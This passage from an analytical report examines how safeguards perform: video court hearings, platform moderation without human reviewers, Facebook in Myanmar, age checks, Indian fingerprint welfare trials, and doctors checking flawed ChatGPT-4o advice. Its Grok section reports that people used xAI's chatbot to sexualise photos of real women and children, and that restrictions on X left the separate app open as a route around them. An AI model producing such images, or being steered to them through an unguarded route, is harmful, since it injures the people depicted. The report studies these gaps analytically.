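However, people offered these explanations after they knew how many patients had died, and a hospital with a good result is likely to credit its own preparation. Nobody varied the parts one at a time. Pittsburgh's staff were also learning a new way of working, and five months may have been too short for doctors to adapt, so deaths might have risen for a while even with order sets and early registration in place. Longer follow-up would have helped to settle this. If deaths had fallen as staff gained experience, with nothing else changed, lack of practice would be the better explanation. A fall only after the hospital supplied the missing parts would suggest that their absence had been the problem.

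The wider evidence suggests that computerised records and ordering do not usually increase hospital deaths. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, a 2024 review, counted 23 results showing significantly fewer deaths, 29 showing no significant effect and two showing significantly more. Many of the 29 may have been too small to detect a modest change. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* (Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues, 2011), for example, followed a single 21-bed adult unit for two years before the system's launch and one year after, and found no change in deaths. But if computerised ordering were dangerous in itself, results like Pittsburgh's should be much more common.

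### Bail hearings by closed-circuit television

Courts have produced stronger before-and-after evidence, with many more cases and a comparison group. On 1 June 1999, Cook County, Illinois, began holding bail hearings by video for most people accused of felonies in Chicago. The defendants sat in a basement room and appeared on a screen in the courtroom. A bail hearing is a check on detention before trial, since the judge decides whether the accused can go home and how large a bond, or financial guarantee, to require. Under the new procedure, this check depended both on a video link that let the judge see the defendant and on a lawyer who knew something about the case.

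Diamond, Bowman and colleagues (2010), in *Efficiency and Cost*, obtained records of 645,117 bail decisions from 1991 to 2007. They calculated the inflation-adjusted average bond for each of the 204 months and tested whether it changed abruptly when video hearings began. Average bonds had been falling by about 0.66% a month. When video hearings began, they jumped by $20,958, or 51%, and then stayed roughly level. The standard error implies a range of about $13,700 to $28,200 for the jump. Bonds rose in all six types of felony examined separately, from 58% for armed robbery to 90% for residential burglary.

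Judges continued to hear homicide and serious sexual assault cases in person. Average bonds in these cases rose by 13%, which chance could explain. Subtracting this from the 51% rise in the video cases leaves about 38 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise because the in-person cases made up less than 3% of felonies. The true change in their bonds could have been anywhere from a 5% fall to a 31% rise, though even a 31% rise is well below the rise in the video cases. The comparison is also limited because the in-person cases involved much more serious charges.

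In the last months of 1998, the county had also moved bail hearings from police courts around the city to one central court. The move is unlikely to have caused the jump in bonds by itself, because bonds didn't jump until June 1999, several months later. But it meant that the county installed the cameras in a busier court. Public defenders had handled a dozen or more bail cases a day in the old courts, while the central court heard 100 to 150. An average hearing took about 30 seconds. Video might have done less harm in a court with more time for each case.

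One of the researchers, Locke Bowman, had sued the county over these hearings in 2006, so he had an interest in the result. But the data came from the court clerk, and the researchers left out two very large bonds that would have made the increase look bigger. They shared their preliminary results with the lawyers in the case on 11 December 2008. By 15 December the county had gone back to live hearings.

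The county had done no research before the launch or in the early period after it, whereas Common Platform had at least a limited evaluation at one site before its national rollout. Defence lawyers complained for years that the hearings were demeaning, but the effect on bonds was hard to see from inside the courtroom. A defendant with a $60,000 bond could not know that the judge might have set $40,000 in person, and the difference became clear only across thousands of cases.

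The study does not show what the right bond would have been in any particular case. The UNC Criminal Justice Innovation Lab's *Impact of remote bail proceedings on bail decisions* notes that the study also leaves out less serious charges and other conditions of release.

### Immigration hearings by video

Video hearings could lead to worse outcomes because judges are harsher towards people on a screen, or because those people defend themselves less. Bringing people into the room may address the first problem, but more help before the hearing might be a better remedy for the second. The Cook County records could not separate these two effects, but Eagly (2015), in *Remote Adjudication in Immigration*, examined them separately in US immigration courts.

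Eagly examined 153,835 cases that judges decided in 2011 and 2012, all involving adults who were detained throughout. About a quarter of the cases were heard by video. The study compared video and in-person cases from the same period, so it was not a before-and-after study. Such a comparison works only if the two groups were otherwise similar. Whether a case was heard by video usually depended on where the detention centre was and whether the courtroom had the equipment. Judges did not send weaker cases to video.

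| Outcome | In person | By video |
|---|---|---|
| Had a lawyer | 18% | 15% |
| Applied for permission to stay | 10% | 7% |
| Won, among those who applied | 40% | 40% |
| Ordered removed from the country | 80% | 83% |

Judges granted applications at the same rate whether people appeared in person or on video, but people on video applied less often. Out of 100 people who appeared in person, about 10 applied and four won. Out of 100 on video, seven applied and about three won. With some 38,000 video cases in the sample, that would mean a few hundred people lost a chance to stay because they didn't apply.

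The gap was wider in eight court areas that made heavy use of both in-person and video hearings. After adjusting for differences such as nationality, charge and judge, Eagly estimated that 8.6% of people would apply if their hearings were in person, compared with 4.5% if they were by video. The estimated shares with a lawyer were 15.0% and 11.2%. Before adjustment, judges in these areas granted 44% of applications when hearings were in person and 39% when they were by video, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

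Location could still distort these results, because Eagly did not adjust for distance from lawyers. A detention centre far from a court may also be far from lawyers, and people held there would have less legal help even if they attended every hearing in person. The equal success rates could also be misleading. If only people with strong claims applied by video, they should have won more often than people who applied in person, so a 40% success rate could still reflect some unfairness.

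Diamond and colleagues describe an earlier study of asylum hearings in 2004 and 2005, which found that people who appeared in person were nearly twice as likely to win as those who appeared by video. How the courts chose which cases to hear by video is unclear, so some of that gap may exist because weaker cases were heard by video more often. Eagly's evidence deserves more weight because she knew more about how cases came to be heard by video and could adjust for more of the differences between them.

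### Screens, lawyers and taking part

Some of the trouble came from bad equipment, which better screens and sound would fix. Cook County's monitors were black and white and sometimes flickered, and the poor contrast made dark-skinned defendants especially hard to see. A defendant who looked at the judge on the monitor was looking away from the camera, so he seemed to be avoiding eye contact. In one immigration hearing that Eagly watched, a detainee pressed his ear against the television speaker to hear the judge.

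Video might change how people come across even when the equipment is good. In experiments with mock juries, jurors often rated child witnesses on a screen as less honest or convincing than those who testified in person. But according to Eagly, several such experiments found no difference in verdicts once the jurors had deliberated. First impressions may matter more to a bail judge who decides alone in 30 seconds. Research on US disability hearings found that some judges approved fewer claims by video and others approved more, so video probably doesn't affect every judge the same way.

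Lack of contact with lawyers would be a problem even if the video were perfect. In Cook County, an investigator spent a few seconds with each defendant and wrote basic details on a chart. A public defender who had never met the defendant read them out in court. If the prosecutor described a conviction that belonged to someone else, the defendant had no private way to tell the lawyer. In immigration courts, a lawyer could sometimes talk to a client over the link, but jail staff were still with the client.

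Diamond and colleagues describe an experiment by Colbert, Paternoster and Bushway that helps to separate the effect of having a lawyer from the effect of appearing by video. All the defendants appeared by video, but the researchers chose at random which ones would have a lawyer in the courtroom. Those with a lawyer were more likely to have their bail reduced or to be released without paying. The lawyers had also gathered information beforehand, so the experiment cannot separate the value of an advocate from that of preparation. It does show that support can improve results even when hearings are still held by video. Diamond and colleagues suggest giving defendants a private channel to their lawyer, with a device that vibrates in the lawyer's pocket when the client wants to talk.

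Later experience also suggests that the effects of video links depend heavily on what people can use them for. The CAIR Coalition (2023), which represents detained immigrants, reports that remote hearings and video calls with clients can save lawyers hours of travel, letting them represent more people. In the courts Eagly studied, by contrast, lawyers still had to drive to detention centres before and after hearings to talk to clients in private. The coalition did not compare case outcomes, so its account is better evidence of time saved than of whether clients did better.

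Having fewer lawyers can explain only part of the fall in applications. People on video had to post their papers in advance instead of handing them over in the courtroom. Of the courts Eagly visited, only Newark gave out a sheet with the addresses. At another centre, a man posted his application to an address that a counsellor had given him, and it came back after the deadline. A finished video procedure would ordinarily include correct addresses and a reliable way to send documents, which these people did not have.

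Detainees who appeared by video also missed the chance to wait in court, where they could have watched other cases, seen which lawyers were good and perhaps gotten a business card. Detainees told lawyers that it was unfair to decide their future over a television, and some may have given up for that reason. An office could offer legal advice by video and explain the process better, but it would be hard to recreate the experience of waiting in court.

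The evidence therefore indicates that missing support contributed more to the immigration results than judges' reactions to a screen did, but it doesn't show how much of the gap better support would close. The relative importance of the causes is less certain in Cook County, because the poor picture, the rushed interviews and the defendant's absence from the courtroom all affected the same 30-second hearing.

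As a fallback, lawyers in immigration court could ask for a hearing in person. Between 2007 and 2012, judges granted about 102 of these requests a year, for less than 0.05% of detained hearings. Requests fell from 1,227 in 2010 to 289 in 2012, and several lawyers told Eagly that they had stopped asking after a judge turned them down. *The Impact of Video Proceedings on Fairness and Access to Justice* (Bannon and Adelstein, 2020) reports that by late 2019, one in six final immigration hearings took place by video.

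## Platform records on content moderation and age checks

Online platforms make so many removal decisions each day that a change in their checks can show up in removal figures within months. The covid-19 pandemic suddenly weakened one of these checks in March 2020, when Facebook and YouTube sent home the people who reviewed posts and videos. Both companies publish quarterly counts of what they remove, so researchers can compare the quarters before and after. The comparison has no control group, such as the Chicago homicide cases that judges continued to hear in person, and the pandemic also changed what people posted.

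### Two ways to cope without reviewers

YouTube normally uses software to find suspicious videos and people to decide whether they break the rules. With few reviewers available during the pandemic, it could either remove only the videos they had time to check, leaving more harmful ones online, or let the software remove videos without human review. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose the second option, knowing it would take down some videos that broke no rules.

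Between April and June 2020, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, roughly twice as many as in the previous quarter. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software found 95% of them. Removals for violent extremism, where YouTube had deliberately accepted more mistakes, rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. According to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000. YouTube reversed about 25% of appealed removals in the first quarter and about 50% in the second. Reinstatements rose from 41,000 to 161,000 videos, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

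YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, or 1.4% of those it removed. That is a minimum for the share removed wrongly, because fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. The true number is probably far below 5.7 million, which is what it would be if half of all removals had been wrong, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. YouTube says its reviewers clear millions of flagged videos in a normal quarter. Without reviewers, many such videos would have been removed, and they could account for a large part of the increase. But YouTube had also set its software to catch a wider range of videos, and the published totals do not separate the two causes.

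YouTube normally gives a channel a strike for breaking the rules, and repeated strikes can close the channel. During the shortage, it gave no strike for a video that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. It also assigned more staff to appeals. A wrongly removed video still lost its maker viewers, but it did not usually count towards closing the channel. YouTube removed about 2 million channels in each quarter, which is consistent with this account, though channels also close for reasons other than strikes.

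Facebook took the opposite course in some areas. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, explains that the company relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury and posts exploiting children. With fewer reviewers, it acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury on Facebook and Instagram, and on fewer posts exploiting children on Instagram. Hate speech removals rose sharply in the same months because Facebook had extended its automated tools to more languages.

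| Posts acted on in 2020, as first published | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
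| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

The figures for the first two quarters come from Rosen and from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). The third-quarter figures come from Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

Instagram's self-injury figures are the best evidence that the missing reviewers mattered, since they fell by almost 80% and recovered once some reviewers were back. The shortage may not explain all of the fall or the recovery. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), a running list of changes to the company's statistics, records that Facebook first classified some self-injury posts from that spring as violent content and later moved them. Facebook also widened its self-injury rules before publishing the third-quarter figures, which would have raised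 the count even without more reviewers.

On Facebook itself, the number of self-injury posts acted on fell from 1.7 million to 911,000. But it had already fallen to 1.7 million from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, and reviewers did not go home until March, so most of the decline since 2019 must have had another cause.

Users are affected by how much harmful material they see. Facebook estimates this by sampling views, a measure it calls prevalence. In spring 2020 it could not calculate prevalence for violent content or adult nudity, because it had prioritized removing posts over measuring them. For suicide and self-injury, Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) gives only an upper limit of 0.05% of views. A fourfold rise in what users saw, from 0.01% to 0.04% of views, would not have changed the published figure.

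### Removals that nobody could appeal

Before the pandemic, users could usually ask for a second review when Facebook or Instagram removed their posts. In spring 2020, the company could not always offer one. Users could still say they disagreed, but Gizmodo reports that the company warned them "we likely won't review content a second time". EFF, a digital rights group, compared how many posts the company restored before and after this change.

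| | Removed, January to March | Restored | Removed, April to June | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, Instagram | 440,000 | 690 | 380,000 | 70 |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | At least 16,200 | 479,000 | 10 |
| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 199,200 | 8.7 million | 533,000 |

Instagram restored 80 posts in all across the terrorism and child nudity categories. At the earlier rate, it would have restored about 600 in the first and 7,800 in the second. Some of that gap could reflect better decisions, because Facebook said it was concentrating on the most harmful posts, which are probably easier to judge. But it is hard to believe that Instagram made only 10 mistakes in 479,000 removals when it had recently been admitting to 16 in every thousand.

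Wrong removals in these categories can do harm. EFF points out that software has trouble telling terrorist propaganda from recordings made to document war crimes, and that the mistakes affect Muslim and Arab communities most.

The last row of the table is harder to explain. EFF took it as evidence that people could still appeal on Facebook, but Gizmodo found no sign that Facebook had handled any appeals about terrorism that quarter. Facebook seems to have found and reversed more than half a million of its own mistakes. A company can therefore correct errors without appeals if it notices them. It is more likely to notice one software fault that removed 100,000 posts than 100,000 separate misjudgements.

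Meta reported almost no appeals partly because of how it defined them. Until 2022 it did not count a user's statement of disagreement as an appeal, although it reviewed many of these cases and restored some posts. That definition does not explain why restorations on Instagram fell. Meta later corrected Instagram's restoration figures for both quarters, but most categories changed very little.

Facebook had told people about the gap, so fewer of them would have waited for an answer that was never coming. But part of the emergency arrangement lasted for years. In 2020 Facebook also began telling some people who reported a post that it had too many reports to review theirs. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that the company was still showing that message three years later for reports its software rated as lower risk. By then Facebook was treating the shortage as normal,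 much as NASA came to accept its faulty O-rings.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2014 and 2015, Facebook had rules against hate speech in Myanmar and a button for reporting it, but hardly anyone who could read the reports. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) found that in 2014 the company had one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. By 2015 it had about four, for 7.3 million active users in Myanmar. In Manila, people who spoke only English also reviewed posts from Myanmar. One told Reuters that when they couldn't understand possible hate speech, they said so and left Facebook to solve the problem.

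Reviewers relied mostly on users to report posts. Su, a Facebook product manager, admitted in *Update on Myanmar* (2018) that few people reported bad content in Burmese. She blamed the reporting tools, unfamiliar rules and a problem with fonts. More than 90% of phones in Myanmar displayed Burmese with a system called Zawgyi, while Facebook's help pages used Unicode, the international standard. On Zawgyi phones, the instructions for reporting a post could appear as gibberish.

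The same problem affected automatic detection. Zawgyi and Unicode use the same numeric codes for different characters, so a computer cannot reliably tell from the codes alone what a post says. According to Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion*, Zawgyi also lets people type a vowel before or after its consonant, as if "cat" and "cta" were the same word. A program looking for one spelling of a slur would miss the other. In about 2018, after the worst of the violence, Facebook began converting posts to Unicode before its detection software read them.

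In 2017, Myanmar's army carried out a violent campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In the last quarter of that year, Facebook's own systems found only 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar, and the rest came from reports. The share its systems found rose to 52% by the second quarter of 2018 and, according to Facebook (2018), to 63% in the third, when the company acted on about 64,000 posts. By June 2018, it had more than 60 reviewers who knew Myanmar's languages. Facebook had about 20 million users there, so each reviewer covered about 330,000 users, compared with 1.8 million in 2015.

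Facebook paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in the country. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) draws on consultations with about 60 people and interviews with Facebook staff. Local groups thought the rules were largely adequate but poorly enforced. Some felt that Facebook had left them to find hate speech without giving them the resources to do it. BSR had editorial control, but it did not audit the company or judge how well its processes worked, so the assessment is better evidence of what local people had experienced than of what went wrong inside Facebook.

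In 2018, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and its response slow and ineffective. The investigators themselves had reported one post four times. It was about a human rights defender, and commenters were calling for him to be killed. Each time, Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules. The post came down weeks later, after the mission turned to a contact at the company.

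Neither report concluded that Facebook's failures caused a particular amount of violence. BSR wrote that posts had been linked to offline violence but that the relationship was "not fully understood". The UN mission called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to discrimination and violence, and regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar. In 2024, UN investigators went further, concluding that coordinated online hate campaigns had been part of the environment in which the atrocities took place. That finding still does not show how much violence better moderation would have prevented.

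Most of the harm that moderation failed to stop in Myanmar would probably have happened even if Facebook had offered no reporting button. But the button may have made some things worse. Frightened users who reported a post and were told it was acceptable had reason to give up, and managers in California who saw few reports in Burmese could conclude that there was little to report. These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

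Human Rights Myanmar, an advocacy group, has since tested the system. Between August 2025 and July 2026 it found 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law. It watched each post for a month, and 132 disappeared in that time, though users may have deleted some of them. The group reported the other 100. Facebook accepted three reports, rejected 89 and never answered eight. The group appealed the rejections, and Facebook accepted about 15% of the appeals. More than a third of the original posts were still online at the end.

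Many of the rejections came exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, and most rejected appeals took exactly 156 hours. Facebook may be automatically closing reports that have waited too long. The group says it can't establish this, and batch processing could produce the same pattern. If Facebook does close reports this way, people are receiving decisions on posts that nobody has assessed, which is more misleading than the frank message Facebook used in 2020.

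The posts the group reported had already stayed up through a month of Facebook's own checks, so they were probably the harder cases. Facebook had also announced in January 2025 that it would remove less content to make fewer mistakes. The low acceptance rate may partly reflect that choice rather than a missing part of the safeguard.

### Age checks in Australia and Britain

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact* (2026). The law penalises platforms that fail to do this, not children or parents. It depends on platforms being able to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, which is difficult even in person.

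Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, a release from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. They had removed over 310,000 more by March. But eSafety (2026) reported that month that a substantial proportion of under-16s still had accounts, had opened new ones or had passed the age checks. The regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

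eSafety is also following children and parents over two years. Three months after the law took effect, most under-16s who had had accounts before still had them or had made new ones, and the main reason given was that the platforms' age checks did not work. CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* describes the overall fall in children with accounts as modest.

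Both sets of figures can be right, because one is a count of accounts and the other is a count of children. If 100 children have three accounts each and platforms close two of each child's accounts, 200 of the 300 accounts are gone but all 100 children are still on social media. The survey counts children, so it is the better guide to whether the law is keeping them off the platforms.

eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* lists some of the faults. Platforms let children take the same check again and again until it judged them to be 16 or over. One platform had allowed an average of 24 attempts a day at a face scan, the eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said in a report by FBC News, though it had since stopped.

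Repeated attempts can turn a fairly accurate check into a weak one. Imagine that a face scan wrongly passes a 14-year-old 5% of the time. If each attempt is independent, the chance of passing at least once in n attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each scan has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a child, and scans are independent, the child has a 14% chance of getting through in three attempts and a 71% chance in 24. Scans of the same face are not really independent, so a child who keeps holding the phone the same way will have a lower chance. One who changes the lighting, puts on make-up or gets an older brother to take the scan may have a higher one. A supplier could truthfully advertise an error rate of 5% per scan even if most 14-year-olds who kept trying got through.

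Platforms also invited children who had already given an age under 16 to take an age check. This safeguard made matters worse. A child rarely has a reason to claim falsely to be under 16, so the platform already had good evidence. If 1,000 such children each take one scan with a 5% error rate, the platform will record about 50 of them as 16 or over, when it could have closed all 1,000 accounts without the scan.

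eSafety found that some platforms had no accessible or effective way for parents to report a child's account. Inman Grant later said that companies had removed barriers to these reports. Shepparton News reported that the regulator had seen no notable change in complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse. This is weak evidence of whether the law protects children, because three months is a short time and the number of complaints depends on how many people know where to complain.

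In Britain, the Online Safety Act has required "highly effective" age checks since July 2025 on sites that carry pornography or content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The regulator, Ofcom, says in its guidance that a check must be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair, but it gives no numerical pass mark. Managers of the courts' Common Platform also had trouble with conditions that lacked a figure. The rules also depend on a site knowing which country a visitor is in. Downloads of VPNs, which can make a visitor appear to be in another country, rose sharply when the checks began.

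Age checks also wrongly reject some adults, who then have to prove their age another way, often with a passport or driving licence. If a face scan wrongly rejects 2% of a million adults, 20,000 people need this fallback. A stricter scan keeps out more children but sends more adults to the fallback, so more identity documents end up on file.

In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers who had broken into a supplier's system might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The supplier had used the photographs to review appeals about age, so many of the people affected were probably trying to correct a decision that they were too young. The age check made this harm possible, through the process meant to correct its mistakes. Australian law requires platforms to offer an alternative to government identity documents and to destroy information collected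 for an age check once they have finished with it, but users cannot easily find out whether a supplier has destroyed their information.

The effect of these age checks on children will be hard to separate from everything else that changed, because no regulator assigned the checks at random. Researchers have, by contrast, randomly assigned identity checks for welfare payments.

### Grok's image editing

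An organisation can also restrict one way into a system and leave another open. In January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Many did this publicly on the social network X, which xAI also owned. The company first restricted image requests in replies on X to paying subscribers, but people could still edit images for free in the separate Grok app and on its website.

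The restriction limited requests to paying customers, who could still ask for the same images. Within a week, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people on X to show them in revealing clothing. Reporters found that the separate Grok app still would.

Covering the busiest route first was a reasonable way to reduce harm quickly, especially because images posted in replies reached the victims and their followers at once. But measuring coverage by the old pattern of use would have overstated the effect if people then moved to the app. For example, if 80% of requests had come through X and half of those users moved, a limit on X would have stopped only 40% of requests. The public announcements could also have led victims to believe that the editing had stopped everywhere. How many people moved is unknown outside the company.

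### What platform figures leave out

Platforms choose which measures to publish, and they tend to prefer ones that can look good even when a problem is large. Facebook reported in 2020 that, of the hate speech it removed, it had found about 95% before any user reported it. If users posted 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removed 100, 95 of which it found first, the published figure would be 95% even though 900 messages were still online. In the third quarter of 2020, Facebook added an estimate of prevalence, which was that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 content views were of hate speech. This was much more useful, but it came too late to show how prevalence had changed in the spring, when the reviewers were away.

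The definitions also change. From late 2022, Meta stopped counting a post as found by its own software if a user had reported it before the company acted. This made only a small difference. Meta's change to the definition of an appeal mattered more, because anyone comparing 2021 with 2023 could mistake it for a change in how many people objected. YouTube also lists its revisions. It once moved misinformation out of a category that also contained spam and scams, so a fall in that category might reflect only that move.

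The logs behind the figures are sometimes incomplete. One of Facebook's systems for removing posts with links kept no record of a removal if nobody tried to view the post within seven days of its creation. The company couldn't work out afterwards how many removals it had missed, so it described its totals as minimums. YouTube corrected its figures for the third quarter of 2023 because of a fault in its reporting system. The number of comments removed rose from 843 million to 894 million, and the number of videos reinstated fell from 31,183 to 26,483. An error of 15% in reinstatements is much too small to account for YouTube's fourfold rise in 2020, but it could easily hide a modest change or make one appear.

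Global totals also make safeguards hard to assess, because a safeguard can work well in English and hardly at all in Burmese. Facebook published some figures for Myanmar in 2018, when those figures were improving. Human Rights Myanmar says that the company now reports its enforcement only globally, and every six months instead of every quarter. The organization could find only one public independent assessment of the company's figures, from 2021.

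Outside researchers can avoid some of this problem by choosing the posts themselves, so that they know the total. Gizmodo describes an experiment in which Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported 300 posts that they believed broke Facebook's rules. Facebook removed about half. The result depends on whether Carlson and her colleague read the rules as Facebook meant them, and posts that researchers can find by searching may be easier or harder to judge than the rest. But because they knew how many posts they had reported, they could calculate the share removed, which can't be done from Facebook's count of 22.5 million hate speech removals alone.

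## Randomised trials of identity checks and human review

Two Indian states let researchers choose by lottery which areas would be the first to get a new fingerprint check for welfare benefits. Both checks went live before everyone's records were ready. In Jharkhand, people without a linked record lost part of their food rations, while in Andhra Pradesh there is little sign that anyone lost money. Staff in Andhra Pradesh could still pay people who had no card or whose fingerprints didn't match, which may explain part of the difference.

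### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

Poor households in India buy subsidised grain from licensed ration shops. In 2016 the eastern state of Jharkhand began requiring customers to use a reader that checked their fingerprints against the records of Aadhaar, the national identity scheme. A household could pass this check only if officials had linked at least one member's Aadhaar number to its ration card.

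Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, used a lottery to decide which of 132 sub-districts would get the identity check first. About 15 million people there were entitled to rations. They measured fraud mainly by leakage, the difference between what the government sent to the shops and what households said they received.

The identity check by itself did not reduce leakage, and it raised the cost of collecting rations by about 17%, including the value of people's time. Among the roughly 23% of households that had no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card at the start, the value of food received fell by about 10%. The average loss across all households was only about 2%, so an official looking at that figure might not have noticed the problem.

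A fingerprint proves that someone from the household came to the shop, but not how much grain they took home. A dealer could take a customer's print, record a sale of 20 kilograms and hand over 18. This kind of fraud would explain why leakage did not fall.

In July 2017 the state began using the sales records to decide how much grain to send. It calculated how much each shop should have left from past deliveries and recorded sales, and subtracted that from the next delivery. Suppose a shop received 1,000 kilograms a month and recorded sales of 900, while the dealer sold the other 100 privately. After ten months the records would show 1,000 kilograms in an empty storeroom. The state would then send nothing, so customers would go without that month's grain and the dealer would lose the illicit income.

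Leakage and the rations that households received both fell sharply after this change. In the sub-districts that got the fingerprint check early, about a third of the cut in grain came out of households' rations, compared with about a fifth elsewhere. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

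The lottery cannot show what the stock reconciliation did, because the state introduced it in both groups of sub-districts at the same time. The economist Jean Drèze and colleagues made this point in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, and complained that summaries of the research gave the impression of experimental evidence that the fingerprint check had cut leakage. They were right about the summaries, since the randomised comparison found no reduction. The later fall in leakage is still good evidence that reconciliation reduced fraud, because the fall was large and began when the state changed how it allocated grain.

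### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

The same three economists had run an earlier trial in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, which covered two programmes (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016, *Building State Capacity*). One guarantees rural households 100 days of paid manual work a year, and the other pays small pensions, mainly to people who are old, widowed or disabled. Workers used to collect their wages from a post office, which was often far away. Many gave their passbooks to a local official, who withdrew the cash for them and could keep some of it.

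Under the new system, a bank's agent paid people in their own village. A worker inserted a smartcard, put a randomly chosen finger on a reader, and received cash and a printed receipt. The lottery covered 296 sub-districts, of which 112 got the system first and 45 got it more than two years later. The researchers used a survey of about 8,000 households to compare these two groups.

After two years, only about half the payments in the early group went to people with cards. The state had planned for a slow start. A village switched to the new system once 40% of its beneficiaries had cards, and from then on the agent paid everyone. People without cards proved their identity the old way, and the agent recorded the payment on a paper list. Cardholders could also get their money if the reader failed. Without this fallback, the 40% threshold could have left more than half of a village unpaid when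 it switched.

Workers in the early group spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment, a fifth less than the comparison group, and got their money about six to ten days sooner. Their earnings from the programme rose by 24%, although the government spent no more on it. The estimated leakage of wages fell from 30.7% to 18%. That estimate is imprecise because many households had several job cards and the researchers had to adjust for them. More households found work through the programme, and the number receiving pensions did not change.

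About 90% of workers who had used the cards preferred them to the old system, though 60% worried that the reader might not work. The state still nearly scrapped the project in 2013, because local officials passed on many more complaints than positive reports. Some of those officials had been stealing money and were losing that income. The number of complaints can therefore overstate the harm a safeguard does, as well as understate it.

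### How much the fallback explains

| | Jharkhand | Andhra Pradesh |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Subsidised grain | Wages and pensions |
| Who handed it over | The same dealer as before | A new agent in the village |
| People without a linked record or card | Had to get a record linked | Could collect without one |
| Leakage | No change from the check alone | Fell by about 41% for wages and 47% for pensions |
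| Collecting the benefit | Cost about 17% more | Took 22 minutes less per wage payment |

Muralidharan and colleagues suspect that the fallback in Andhra Pradesh, which they at first saw as a loophole, is an important reason why the cards did not exclude people. Some people in the villages that switched never got a card, which makes a rough test possible. Pensioners without cards had a monthly income about 2 rupees lower than the comparison group, on an average of 236. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%, so a loss as large as the one in Jharkhand is unlikely.

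The figures for workers are harder to interpret. Households without cards in these villages earned 55 rupees a week less from the programme than households in the comparison group. The researchers think, plausibly, that people who worked less had less reason to enrol for a card, but the figures would look much the same if officials had given less work to people without cards. The pension figures are better evidence here because a pensioner's entitlement does not depend on finding work.

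The fallback cannot explain the rest of the good result. People with and without cards saved the same amount of time, about 33 minutes per payment, so the time saving probably came from paying people in their own village, a change Jharkhand did not make. Leakage fell only among people with cards, probably because the fingerprint check made it much harder for officials in Andhra Pradesh to keep claiming wages in the names of people who had received neither work nor money.

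Andhra Pradesh also had more practice. The trial took place in eight districts where the first attempt had stalled, and banks had solved the main problems elsewhere by the time the state tried again. Senior officials gave the project a lot of attention. A less capable state might have run the fallback badly, with agents refusing to pay anyone who was not on an up-to-date list.

The fallback also allowed some fraud to continue. About 11% of the households on the work programme's records did not exist or had moved away, and the cards did not significantly reduce that share because officials could still claim payments without a fingerprint. The state tolerated this to avoid cutting off people with a genuine claim. Jobcentre appointments were a similar fallback for people who failed GOV.UK Verify, but those claimants still had to prove their identity. A better test would randomly assign the fallback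 within one programme.

### Doctors checking a language model

In Rosa's office, a person also has to check the software. Several recent experiments have measured how well people do this by giving them AI advice that is sometimes wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

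Doctors who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed recommendations affected only the three cases they were about, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

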